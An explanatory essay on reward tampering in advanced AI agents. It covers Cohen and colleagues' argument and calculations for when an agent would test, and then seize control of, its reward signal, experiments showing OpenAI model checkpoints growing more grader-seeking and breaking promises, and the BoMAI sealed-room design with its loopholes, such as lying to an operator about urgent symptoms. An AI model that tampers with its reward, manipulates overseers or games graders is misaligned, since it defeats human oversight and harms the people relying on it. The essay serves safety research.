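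The fraction on the left is the posterior odds of the cell model against the key model. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds. The product after it is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the cell model predicted the record than the key model did.

Suppose both models predict the same observations and the agent has sent only ordinary answers. Each reward of 1 multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.7/0.7, and each reward of 0 multiplies it by 0.3/0.3, so the ratio stays at 1 however many answers the agent sends. An agent that starts with odds of 1 to 4 against the cell model keeps those odds as long as it sends only ordinary answers.

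The weights of the key and cell models can change because other models lose weight. For example, the key model might have a prior weight of 0.4, the cell model 0.1, and a model on which every reward is a fair coin toss the remaining 0.5. After a hundred ordinary answers, seventy of which earned a 1, the coin model has almost no weight left, so the key model has about 0.8 and the cell model about 0.2. The evidence has roughly doubled both weights but left their ratio at four to one.

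BoMAI's convergence guarantee does not help identify which feature is being rewarded, because it covers only the actions that the agent and its mentor take, and both models predict the results of those actions equally well.

An accident can distinguish the two models. Suppose each observation includes a video frame of the key the operator presses, and one day a stray particle changes a stored 1 to a 0. The agent's history now contains a reward of 0 alongside a picture of a finger on the 1 key. The key model gave that combination a probability of zero, so its weight drops to zero, while a cell model that allows for rare faults keeps a positive weight.

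An accident could contradict other models of reward, but not a model on which reward is whatever the agent's program reads from the cell, because the rewards in the history are those readings. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) bases its argument on this asymmetry. If designers send a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

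### A box and a camera

In the main example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program recognises the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Assuming a correct measure is generous to the designers, and it rules out a badly chosen measure as the cause of any later problem.

Cohen described two models of this arrangement in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Reward equals the number the box displays on the distal model, and the number the camera records on the proximal model. He took the terms from the "problem of distal content" in philosophy, which asks why a perception is of a distant object and not of the light that reaches the eye. Each link in the reward process gives a possible model, including one on which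 reward equals the number sent down the wire after the program has recognised the digits. In the earlier example, the key model is distal and the cell model is proximal.

One of the interviewers asked why the designers couldn't just tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen answered that the program has to choose actions somehow, and that he had seen no convincing way to turn a sentence into a procedure that chooses the actions the sentence asks for. (He did not claim that it was impossible. Language models now follow written instructions quite well, but developers train them to do so partly with rewards, which brings the same question back.)

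The agent can find out which feature is being rewarded by putting a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. It then receives the number on the paper as its reward, which rules out the distal model.

### Six assumptions

The argument that an advanced agent would carry out such a test, and then take control of its reward, rests on six assumptions, which Cohen went through in the interview:

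1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including where reward comes from, at least as well as a person does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes weighing what a test costs against what the answer would be worth.
3. Its prior does not favour the distal model so strongly that the proximal model is not worth considering.
4. Testing between the two models is cheap.
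5. If the agent has a rich enough set of actions, some course of action probably exists that would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

Cohen supports assumption 1 with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to use the first few plays of each game to find out what earns points, and the rest to earn them. He thinks much economically valuable work is similar, because the worker has to discover along the way what counts as success.

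Cohen has designed an advanced agent that violates Assumption 2, although the assumption sounds like part of the definition of such an agent. His pessimistic agent considers a range of plausible models and judges every plan by the worst forecast among them. If any of those models predicts that an unfamiliar experiment will turn out badly, the agent does not run it, however much it might have learned.

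The first four assumptions lead to the test, while assumptions 5 and 6 concern what the agent can do with the result.

### The value of one test

To find how small a weight on the proximal model is enough to make a test worthwhile, suppose the operator in the key and cell example is slightly stricter, so that ordinary answers earn an average of 0.6 per step under both models. The agent has 1,000 steps left. As before, the peculiar string earns 0 under the key model and 1 under the cell model, but under the cell model the agent can now keep earning 1 at every later step. Let $p$ be the posterior weight of the cell model and $1-p$ that of the key model.

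An agent that never sends the string expects a total of 600. Suppose it instead sends the string once and afterwards does whatever pays better. Under the key model it loses one step's earnings and ends with 999 × 0.6 = 599.4. Under the cell model it ends with 1,000. The test therefore pays when

$$(1-p)\times 599.4+p\times 1000>600,\qquad\text{that is, when } p>\frac{0.6}{400.6}\approx 0.0015.$$

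In general, if ordinary work earns $q$ per step and $m$ steps remain, a test pays when the odds $p/(1-p)$ exceed $q/\big((1-q)m\big)$. With $q=0.6$, the thresholds are:

| Steps left | Weight on the cell model above which a test pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.0015 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000015 |

These thresholds apply to an agent that plans with the whole mixture. An agent that plans only with its most probable model ignores the cell model while $p$ is below one half. Once $p$ is above one half, it sends the string only because it expects reward for doing so. Planning with a single model therefore removes the incentive to test, but it makes the agent's behaviour depend entirely on which model has the higher prior probability.

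Ordinary answers never change the odds between the two models, so $p/(1-p)$ is still the prior odds. Under AIXI's prior, each extra bit in a model's shortest program halves its weight, and odds of 0.0015 correspond to a difference of about 9.4 bits. So if the shortest program for the cell model is no more than nine bits longer than the one for the key model, a test is worthwhile over a horizon of 1,000 steps. Nine bits is very little, since a computer uses eight to store a single character. Each doubling of the horizon allows one more bit of difference.

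Now suppose that, whichever model is true, the test carries a one in ten chance that the operator sees the gibberish and switches the agent off for good, ending its reward. The expected total from testing drops to about 539 under the key model and 900 under the cell model, and the threshold rises more than a hundredfold, to about 0.17. The calculation is therefore much more sensitive to how people respond to a suspicious action than to the one step of lost reward. Cohen replies in the interview that a brilliant agent can usually think of an experiment that loses little expected reward. That is plausible for an agent that can act freely in the world. But he concedes that if an agent's only actions are chess moves, it is hard to see how any choice of moves could make the computer's verdict differ from the result on the board.

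The horizon is the other large influence, and designers can choose it. An agent that counts only its next few rewards has little time to benefit from what it learns, so Cohen expects a sufficiently short-sighted agent not to behave this way. He warns that it matters how "short" is measured, because an agent that maximises reward over the next hour might only need to break the clock that ends the hour, which could be far easier than anything people had in mind when they decided that an hour was safe.

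### From the test to taking control

After the paper test, the agent plans with the proximal model, on which the ideal future is one where the camera records a 1 at every step. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for the public in The Conversation, the researchers argue that asteroids, cosmic rays and people could all interfere with the camera, and that more energy can always reduce this risk further. They think an agent that maximises expected reward has no reason to stop reducing the risk, so it would end up competing with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth, and would win if assumptions 5 and 6 hold.

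The interviewers asked Cohen whether it would be easier for such an agent to overwrite the number in its own memory and leave the world alone. He answered that people would notice and switch it off, so this would be a poor way to collect reward over the long term. To come close to the maximum reward, the agent would also have to stop people from interfering.

They also asked whether the distinction between the two models mattered, since an agent with the right goal might also seek power to prevent interruption. Cohen agreed that it might. But if the agent were convinced that reward equals the number on the box, it would use its power to raise that number, which by assumption means making the world better. If reward came from a person's satisfaction, taking over the world might well leave that person dissatisfied. The catastrophe therefore requires both a proximal model and an available plan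 for securing the reward.

The full argument depends on assumptions 5 and 6, which concern the balance of power between machines and people, and the likelihood ratio doesn't support either one. The earlier part of the argument doesn't need them, because even an agent too weak to take over anything can work out that one peculiar string is worth trying.

### Whether the prior already favours the intended feature

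If the record of past rewards can't distinguish between the models, the agent has to rely on its prior, which might favour the model its designers intended. Cohen accepts this for a chess program. "The world is a chess board, and winning earns reward" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes the Earth and a computer on it that simulates chess and stores the result. An agent with a strong preference for simple hypotheses would give the more complex one so little weight that it would never make a move to test it.

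He replies that most useful agents will not live in such small worlds. An agent that works with cameras, computers and people has to model them anyway. Once its model of the world includes the camera, specifying that reward equals what the camera records adds little to the description. Assumption 3 also needs only a prior that does not lean very far against the proximal model, not one that favours it.

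The nine-bit figure shows how much depends on "little" and "very far". In a detailed model of an office, the key and the cell are both small parts of the scene, and it is not obvious which takes more bits to specify. A difference of ten or twenty bits in either direction seems quite possible. Ten bits would be enough to remove the incentive to test over 1,000 steps, but over a long enough horizon any fixed difference will be too small to remove it. No one has measured the difference for a realistic agent.

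To widen the gap between the distal and proximal models, one interviewer suggested covering the camera with paper a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen pointed out that this message also has to reach the agent somehow. If the designers press a button to mark a reward as invalid, the agent can adopt the model "reward is what the camera sees, except when someone presses the button". That model fits the training record as well as the distal model does, and it still predicts high reward for covering the camera when nobody presses the button. The exception makes the model a little more complicated, and Cohen thought it might be worth finding out whether many such exceptions could make proximal models complicated enough for an agent to ignore them. BoMAI's designers instead chose a prior that penalises models for the memory they use.

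### Whether agents pursue reward at all

Another objection is that the mathematics is correct but does not describe the systems people build. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. Suppose eating pizza triggers reward in a person's brain. That person is a reward optimiser only if they would reliably give up the pizza for the reward alone.

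He is writing about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The reward goes to the procedure that adjusts the network and need not be one of the network's inputs. Reward strengthens whatever computation produced the action. A robot that receives reward for putting rubbish in a bin acquires habits that concern rubbish and bins. It may later learn that a button triggers the reward, but its training has never strengthened a tendency to seek out the button, so it has no particular reason to press it. One of Cohen's interviewers compared this with a breeder who keeps the best dog of every litter. The dogs get better at the task without needing to know that they are being selected.

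This does not apply to AIXI or the Bayesian agents described so far, because they calculate each action's expected reward and choose the action with the highest. A commenter made this point in the discussion under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, and added that tree search, which game programs use to look ahead through possible moves, also maximises reward directly. Turner agreed about AIXI in theory. The disagreement is about whether training produces networks that resemble it.

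In Hear This Idea, Cohen replied that a network that masters a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should do. In his argument, "reward" means any observation that plays this role. Such an observation always arrives through a physical process, so an agent can interfere with it. He also replied that an agent that isn't trying to collect reward is unlikely to do so far better than any person could.

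He also argues that the dispute is partly about wording. Where a critic says that a chess program wants to win, he would say that the program is certain its reward comes from winning. Both descriptions predict the same moves. In his terms, the critic is claiming that training will produce a huge bias towards the distal model, which contradicts assumption 3. Put this way, the claim can be tested against evidence, but it may still be right, since policy-gradient training might well produce that bias.

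The video-game reply works best for agents that keep receiving reward while they act. Many networks receive none after training ends, so they must act on the tendencies they already have. Cohen expects such networks to be of limited use in some settings because they cannot correct a mistaken idea of their goal. This is a prediction about which systems people will want to build, and it may or may not prove correct.

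The interviewers raised evolution as a counterexample. Natural selection favours people who leave many descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and selects only on what happens in the real world, so it has not had time to adapt people to inventions such as sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could simulate sperm banks in advance and train the policy on the results. But this reply depends on the algorithm having such a model, and the policy-gradient methods that Turner discusses have none.

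In slides from 2026, the philosopher de Font Reaulx describes an alternative in which reward is not the agent's goal. In a standard decision process, reward both teaches the agent and is its target. In the alternative, a hidden parameter determines what has value, and reward signals are only observations of that parameter. An agent of this kind would gain nothing by faking its reward signals, provided it knew they were fake. But it would still need a prior belief about how reward signals relate to the parameter. If key presses have value under one candidate parameter and the contents of the cell have value under another, and both candidates predict the same signals, their likelihood ratio is 1, as before.

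Turner has since revised part of his view. He wrote in 2025 that he had not understood in 2022 how pretraining on text could give a language model thoughts about reward, which reinforcement learning might then strengthen. He said that whether this happens is an empirical question.

### Experiments on trained models

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to determine what large language models are pursuing. These models are not explicit Bayesian learners with a list of world-models and posterior weights, so the likelihood-ratio argument does not apply to them directly. But it is similarly hard to tell what they are pursuing from how they behave in training. A grader (an automated process that scores the model's outputs) usually rewards what the developers intended, and as long as it does, a model that follows the grader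 behaves exactly like one that follows the developers.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether the model follows the grader's preferences or users' preferences by changing what it believed about the grader. They generated thousands of artificial memos, news articles, academic papers and other documents describing fictional preferences. In one set, OpenAI's grader favoured comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users favoured explicit loops. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks. If the first copy writes comprehensions much more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preferences.

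The documents have to describe both parties' preferences. In preliminary experiments that described only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that used comprehensions might have been trying to please the users. Stating the preferences in the prompt was also a problem, because models sometimes recognised such a prompt as a test. One model sided with the users because it thought the graders would reward that.

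Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please a different party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks the method identified the right party each time. One copy of the version trained to please the grader was told that the grader liked comprehensions and users preferred loops, and another copy was told the reverse. Their rates of comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points. The version trained to please users did less well, and it leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's lean towards the grader. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that a change in the measure between two versions of a model is easier to interpret than a single small value.

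Their main result is a change of this kind. They took four checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training, from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law that served as a control. They averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. The lean towards the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints against each of the other three parties. The balance among those three changed comparatively little, which counts against the idea that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to any authority. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks and mixed on others, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

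Quotation marks and loops are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a task that involves honesty. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then cannot finish its assignment without that tool. The table shows the proportion of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
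|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint followed the grader in both directions. It had broken the promise at a rate close to 87 per cent before seeing any of the documents, so the larger change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. On a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report, the late checkpoint again showed a much larger gap than the early one.

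These results count against the view that reward training leaves a model caring only about the task, at least for this run. They do not show a model choosing the memory cell over the key, because they contrast the grader's preference, which corresponds to the key in the earlier example, with what the developers wanted the key to indicate. A model can care a lot about which key a grader will press without caring where the computer stores the result. The measure also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other goal from further training.

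Training a model to cheat seems to strengthen the tendency, though the size of the effect can vary widely between models. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that outside researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how programming tasks are scored. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader on the comprehension feature was 86 percentage points after this training, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, it was 15 points compared with 2.

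Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model against deceptive behaviour generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. In 2026, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Anthropic then suppressed the internal representation of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, during training tasks. The model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so its representation of the grader was helping to produce the rewarded behaviour.

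## Using the prior to choose the feature

When two models fit the record equally well, the prior determines which one BoMAI plans with. Cohen and colleagues therefore gave BoMAI a prior meant to rank a certain kind of model highest.

They only need the prior to pick out a model whose rewards don't depend on anything the current episode's actions cause outside the operator's room; it doesn't have to pick out the key. An agent that plans with such a model has no reason to meddle with the outside world, since nothing it caused there would change the total reward it is trying to maximise.

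### The room and its causal diagram

The sealed room has one door, and no information can leave while the door is closed. An episode has $m$ steps, and if the operator asks to leave early, the system fills in the missing rewards before the door opens. The next episode starts only when an operator begins it and the door locks again.

BoMAI can therefore affect the outside world only through what the operator does after he leaves, and by then it has received every reward for that episode. (The proposed design puts the operator in a glass box inside layers of near-vacuum and concrete, because the argument fails if anything leaks.)

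A causal diagram represents this with arrows from causes to their direct effects. Event B is causally descended from event A if a chain of arrows leads from A to B. One chain in BoMAI's diagram leads from an action to the text on the screen, then to the operator's opinion of it, then to the key he presses. Another leads from the action to what he does at home that evening, then to the state of the room in later episodes, but never to a reward in the current episode.

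Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if it models a feature $F$ such that no causal path from an episode's actions to $F_t$ in the same episode passes through an outside-world feature. A model of the operator's key press is benign, but if something BoMAI writes could lead the operator to have the memory cell altered, a model of what the cell will hold after he has gone home and come back is not benign.

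A model of the cell can still be benign. In the earlier example, a peculiar string made faulty display software overwrite the cell during the episode. That causal chain runs through the computer without passing through the outside world, so the cell model and the key model both seem benign. Cohen and colleagues deal with such faults separately, partly by running BoMAI on a formally verified operating system.

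The word "benign" also suggests more than the definition guarantees. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai objected that such an agent would still manipulate the operator's mind for reward if it could. Cohen accepted this and later used "unambitious" in the paper's title. In a smaller example from the same discussion, the operator asks whether his symptoms need emergency treatment, and the true answer is yes. BoMAI has a reason to answer no, because otherwise he will leave and its remaining rewards will be 0.

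### Why a favourable diagram is not enough

The diagram describes the real room, but BoMAI plans with a learned model, and the guarantee that this model is accurate covers only messages that BoMAI or its mentor sends.

Suppose some message would lead the operator, once outside, to start a process that ends with someone changing a stored reward to 1. If BoMAI has never sent such a message, a model of the stored reward can fit BoMAI's record as well as a model of the reward the operator enters. An agent that plans with the model of the stored reward sends the message.

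Cohen and colleagues conclude from this that, in general, favourable properties of a causal influence diagram do not by themselves show that an agent in that situation will behave well. A causal influence diagram is a causal diagram that also marks an agent's decisions and goals. The agent acts on the causal structure of its own model, so Cohen and colleagues have to give it a reason to prefer models that share the real causal structure.

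### A machine with two work tapes

BoMAI's model class consists of Turing machines, which have a finite set of internal states, a list of rules, and heads that read and write symbols on tapes divided into cells. BoMAI's machines have five tapes and alternate between an episode phase and a phase between episodes.

| Tape | What it holds | During an episode | Between episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | BoMAI's actions, in order | The head moves on to read each action | The head's first move starts the next episode |
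| Noise | Random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability | Readable | Readable |
| Output | Bits that encode observations and rewards | Writable | Locked |
| Bounded work tape | Working memory of $\ell$ cells | Usable | Usable |
| Unbounded work tape | Working memory without limit | The head cannot move | Usable |

The noise tape makes the outputs random, so the machine defines a probability for every possible output given the actions.

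One machine that predicts the real set-up accurately uses the unbounded tape between episodes to simulate the operator going home, talking to people and coming back. It then copies a description of the room onto the bounded tape. During the episode, it calculates the operator's response to each action using only the bounded tape's $\ell$ cells, while the simulation of the outside world is paused. After $m$ actions, it can use the unbounded tape again, and it simulates what has happened outside in the meantime.

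A machine that freezes the outside world during an episode loses no accuracy, because nothing outside can affect the room before the episode ends. It needs only a finite number of cells, since the room's contents have only finitely many possible configurations. But a machine whose rewards depend on what the episode's actions will cause outside has to produce those rewards during the episode, when memory is scarce. Cohen and colleagues expect this second machine to need a longer bounded tape, and their prior gives less weight to machines with longer ones.

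### The prior

Let $\nu_k^{<\ell}$ be the world-model that the $k$-th Turing machine computes with $\ell$ cells on its bounded tape. Its prior weight in the 2021 paper is

$$w(\nu_k^{<\ell})\;\propto\;\frac{\beta^{\,\mathrm{Space}(\nu_k^{<\ell})}}{S_k^2\,N_{S_k}},\qquad \mathrm{Space}(\nu_k^{<\ell})=\ell+\log_2 S_k.$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", with a constant that makes all the weights sum to 1. $S_k$ is the number of internal states of machine $k$, and $N_{S_k}$ is the number of different machines with that many states. The designers choose $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the prior penalise memory more heavily.

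The logarithm accounts for the information a machine can store in its internal state. Doubling the number of states adds as much memory as one extra binary cell. In Cohen and colleagues' earlier version, space meant only $\ell$, and the weight was proportional to $\beta^\ell$, with the dependence on the machine left unspecified. A machine could then have avoided part of the penalty by storing information in its states.

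Dividing by $N_S$ splits a fixed amount of weight equally among all machines with $S$ states, and dividing by $S^2$ helps keep the total over all $S$ finite. The prior also needs finite entropy, because the proof that BoMAI eventually stops needing its mentor requires it to start with finite uncertainty, and so to have only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that the entropy is finite using the claim that $N_S$ grows exponentially in $S$. A direct count of possible rule tables gives somewhat faster growth, with $\log N_S$ of order $S\log S$, but the sum in their proof still converges.

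For example, a machine with 1,024 states could run with either 1,000 or 1,010 cells. The logarithm adds 10 in both cases, so the two models have space 1,010 and 1,020. The denominators are equal and cancel, so the ratio is $\beta^{10}$.

| $\beta$ | Prior weight of the 1,010-cell model relative to the 1,000-cell model | Handicap in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 10 |
| 0.1 | $10^{-10}$ | 33 |
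| 0.01 | $10^{-20}$ | 66 |

If the larger model assigns twice as much probability as the smaller one to what actually happens at every step, it gains one bit per step and catches up after 10 steps at $\beta=0.5$, or about 66 at $\beta=0.01$. If the two models always predict equally well, the handicap never shrinks. So the penalty only delays a model that needs its extra memory to predict correctly, but it can permanently disadvantage one that uses the memory to model consequences BoMAI never observes.

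An earlier version of the prior penalised computing time, and Paul Christiano found a serious flaw in it during the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. He supposed that an honest simulation of the physics of one episode takes at least $10^{15}$ steps. Even with $\beta=0.999$, the penalty would reduce the simulation's weight by a factor of about $e^{10^{12}}$. A program could avoid nearly all of this penalty by computing a table of predictions for the first $N$ episodes in advance and then looking up the answers, because the prior did not penalise the time spent preparing the table. The prior would favour the honest simulation only for an $N$ so large that the speed penalty would not help until long after the agent had become extremely capable. Cohen conceded that he had not noticed how bad the problem was before the asymptotic limit. The memory penalty belongs to a later, completely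 different prior.

### The assumption and the theorem

The safety result concerns models that are $\varepsilon$-accurate on-policy. In symbols, for a model $\nu$, a policy $\pi$ and the history $h_{<i}$ before episode $i$, the condition is

$$d\big(P^\pi_\mu(\cdot\mid h_{<i}),\,P^\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid h_{<i})\big)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $d$ is total variation distance. This is a strict requirement because it covers the entire infinite future. Suppose the operator presses 1 with probability 0.701 at every step and a model says 0.700. Over some millions of steps, a simple count of the presses would distinguish the two, so the distance is close to 1 and the model fails. To pass, a model's errors must become so small or rare that they hardly matter even when added up forever.

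Under the Space Requirements Assumption, for small enough $\varepsilon$, with probability 1, every non-benign model that is $\varepsilon$-accurate on-policy after any episode $i$ uses more space than $\mu$. Intuitively, an accurate model has to represent the room, and representing outside events as well takes extra memory.

The assumption also requires the room to be effectively sealed. The true environment $\mu$ is perfectly accurate and cannot use more space than itself, so the assumption can hold only if $\mu$ is benign. If BoMAI's messages could affect its current rewards through events outside the room, $\mu$ would not be benign, and the assumption would be false whatever the prior.

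A lemma provides the link to the prior. It states that

$$\lim_{\beta\to0}\;\inf_\pi\;P^\pi_\mu\big[\exists i_0\;\forall i>i_0:\ \mathrm{Space}(\hat\nu^{(i)})\le\mathrm{Space}(\mu)\big]=1,$$

where $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ is the most probable model at the start of episode $i$. In words, designers can make it as likely as they wish that BoMAI eventually stops planning with any model heavier than the truth, and this holds for whatever policy it follows.

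To prove it, Cohen and colleagues combine all the heavier models into one mixture, $\rho$, with their total prior weight. If any heavier model is the most probable one, then $\rho$ has at least as much posterior weight as $\mu$. This requires the likelihood ratio of $\rho$ to $\mu$ to reach at least $c$, the ratio of $\mu$'s prior weight to $\rho$'s. When $\mu$ is true, the likelihood ratio starts at 1 and does not grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches $c$ is at most $1/c$. As $\beta$ shrinks, every heavier model loses prior weight relative to $\mu$, so $c$ grows without limit.

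With $c=100$, for example, the heavier models have at most a 1 per cent chance of ever producing the most probable model. This is slightly stronger than the lemma, which covers only what happens eventually.

This requires an extremely small $\beta$, though. If $\mu$'s machine has $S$ states, the heavier models include all $N_S$ machines with $S$ states and one more cell than $\mu$, and together these have $N_S\,\beta$ times $\mu$'s weight. To get $c=100$, the designers therefore need $\beta$ below $1/(100N_S)$. Even if $\mu$'s machine had only 100 states, $N_S$ would exceed $10^{30}$, and $\beta$ would have to be below $10^{-32}$. Each extra cell would then lower the log of a model's prior weight by more than 100 bits.

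The same penalty applies to $\mu$ when it competes with cruder models. If $\mu$ needs a million more cells than a rough approximation, the evidence for it in the record must exceed a hundred million bits before it has the higher posterior weight. BoMAI's guarantees of eventual accuracy hold for any $\beta$ above 0, because $\mu$ always keeps some weight, but a value small enough for safety could delay that accuracy enormously.

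The Eventual Benignity theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta\to0}P^{\pi^B}_\mu\big[\exists i_0\;\forall i>i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)}\text{ is benign}\big]=1,$$

where $\pi^B$ is BoMAI's policy, including the episodes that it hands to its mentor. The proof combines three statements:

- **Accuracy (proved, if $\mu$ is in the class).** With probability 1, there comes an episode after which $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ is always $\varepsilon$-accurate on-policy. This follows from a theorem that Hutter published in 2009.
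- **Space requirements (assumed).** With probability 1, every non-benign model with that accuracy uses more space than $\mu$.
- **The lemma (proved).** With probability approaching 1 as $\beta$ shrinks, there comes an episode after which $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ never uses more space than $\mu$.

Suppose all three hold, and consider an episode late enough for accuracy and the lemma to apply. If $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ were non-benign, then by assumption its accuracy would make it heavier than $\mu$, which contradicts the lemma. So $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ is benign from then on. The first two statements have probability 1, so the conclusion holds with at least the probability that the lemma does.

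The theorem doesn't specify when $i_0$ occurs. Cohen considered having the mentor choose every action until the dangerous period was over, but found that this doesn't work. The accuracy in question also concerns BoMAI's own policy, so extending the mentor's control delays the episode at which that accuracy is reached. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI can learn from the mentor's episodes that opening the door ends its rewards. They expect it to learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world to form elaborate plans there.

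### Ten environments

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption in OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated environments for comparing learning agents. For each environment, they considered the neural network agents that scored above the median on the public leaderboard and chose the one with the least memory, measured by the width of its largest hidden layer. They measured the size of an environment by the dimension of its state space, and left out environments in which the agent sees raw pixels.

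| Environment | State dimension | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

The widths mostly rise with dimension (rank correlation about 0.9), with exceptions such as the drop from 20 to 8 between the first two rows. The last two environments have the same dimension, but one agent's network is four times as wide as the other's, so something besides dimension must affect width.

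Cohen and colleagues present this test as preliminary. It tests a loose analogue of the assumption, that larger environments need more memory. The assumption itself is about two models of the same surroundings, one covering the room and the other covering the room plus some outside events. They suggest testing pairs of environments in which one strictly contains the other, but they had found no such data.

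Also, the networks were built to choose good actions, which may require much less than predicting everything that will be observed. An above-median score is a much weaker standard than predictions that stay within $\varepsilon$ of the truth forever. A programmer who picks a width of 64 has found a size that works, but it may be far larger than the smallest possible one. These ten rows make the general intuition a little more plausible, but they could look the same if the assumption were false.

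### Whether outside events need much memory

Because the architecture does not penalise memory used between episodes, a program has one way to model outside events with little penalty. Before an episode begins, it could use the unbounded tape to simulate what the operator would do after reading each of a million possible messages. If it found one that would lead him to have the stored reward altered, it could copy just that message onto the bounded tape. During the episode, it would only need to check whether BoMAI had sent that message.

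Such a program may need more space than $\mu$, which is all the assumption requires. With a very small $\beta$, even one extra cell is penalised heavily. But the difference might be only the few hundred cells that hold the message, so a similar saving elsewhere in the program would cancel it. Anyone who imagines that an entire outside world has to fit on the bounded tape will overestimate the margin.

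In a prize-winning comment on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, David Krueger described another saving. An accurate model of the operator has to include his thoughts about what he will do after he leaves, and a program could use that part of the calculation to predict both what he types now and what happens later. Cohen replied that the overlap will be incomplete because the operator will not think of everything outside the room that affects later episodes. They were discussing an earlier assumption about computing time, but the point also applies to memory, because an accurate model of the room already needs cells to represent the operator's plans for the evening.

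### Models that are wrong about untried actions

Another commenter asked why BoMAI needed any of this machinery. If a model predicts a high reward for tampering, BoMAI will act on the prediction and so test it. Each time the prediction is false, the model loses weight. This can happen only finitely often, so BoMAI eventually stops acting on such predictions, and even an ordinary prior would lead to that result in the limit.

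Cohen accepted the logic but said he wanted a proof that did not depend on dangerous behaviour along the way. In his approach, predictions about tampering become harmless without BoMAI ever having to test them. The commenter replied that the theorem does not establish this much, since it too only describes what happens eventually. That description is fair, but the lemma gives Cohen part of what he wanted. With high probability it excludes heavier models from the start, though it does not exclude lighter models that are still inaccurate.

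A different objection is that a model could be accurate about every action BoMAI takes and wrong about the rest. Suppose the mentor's best action earns 0.6, an untried action B earns 0.7, and another untried action A earns 0.9. A model predicts the first two rewards correctly but predicts 0 for A. BoMAI chooses B, receives 0.7 as predicted, and never learns that A earns 0.9. The model could remain the most probable forever. Whoever wrote such a model could choose which actions it underrates, and so steer BoMAI to any action that does at least as well as the mentor.

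The commenter worried that the program might contain a simulated intelligence with its own goals, which chose B for its effects outside the room. The model class contains every machine with the right layout, so it would include such a program even if nobody wrote one deliberately. Cohen answered that the example describes a family of models, one for each way of choosing the favoured action. If the choice depends on the actions' effects outside the room, the model's rewards depend on outside events, and the assumption is meant to exclude that model. If the choice doesn't depend on those effects, the model is benign.

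He also saw an advantage in planning with a single model. Many programs of this kind, each with a small weight, could together influence an agent that plans with the mixture, but BoMAI follows only the model with the highest weight. Even so, for the older prior, he estimated about a one in five chance that such programs would dominate at some finite time, and said this was high enough to concede the point.

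Cohen's answer about the favoured action depends on how a program arrives at its outputs, but the definition of modelling a feature depends only on the outputs. This makes the definition of "benign" far too easy to satisfy. Suppose a model assigns reward 1 to one message, because the program predicts that the operator will later have the memory altered, and 0 to every other message. The room contains a record of the messages BoMAI has sent, so there is a real-world feature that equals 1 if the latest message on record is that one, and 0 otherwise. This feature matches the model's rewards under every sequence of actions, and nothing outside the room affects it. The model is therefore benign by definition, although an agent that plans with it will send the message.

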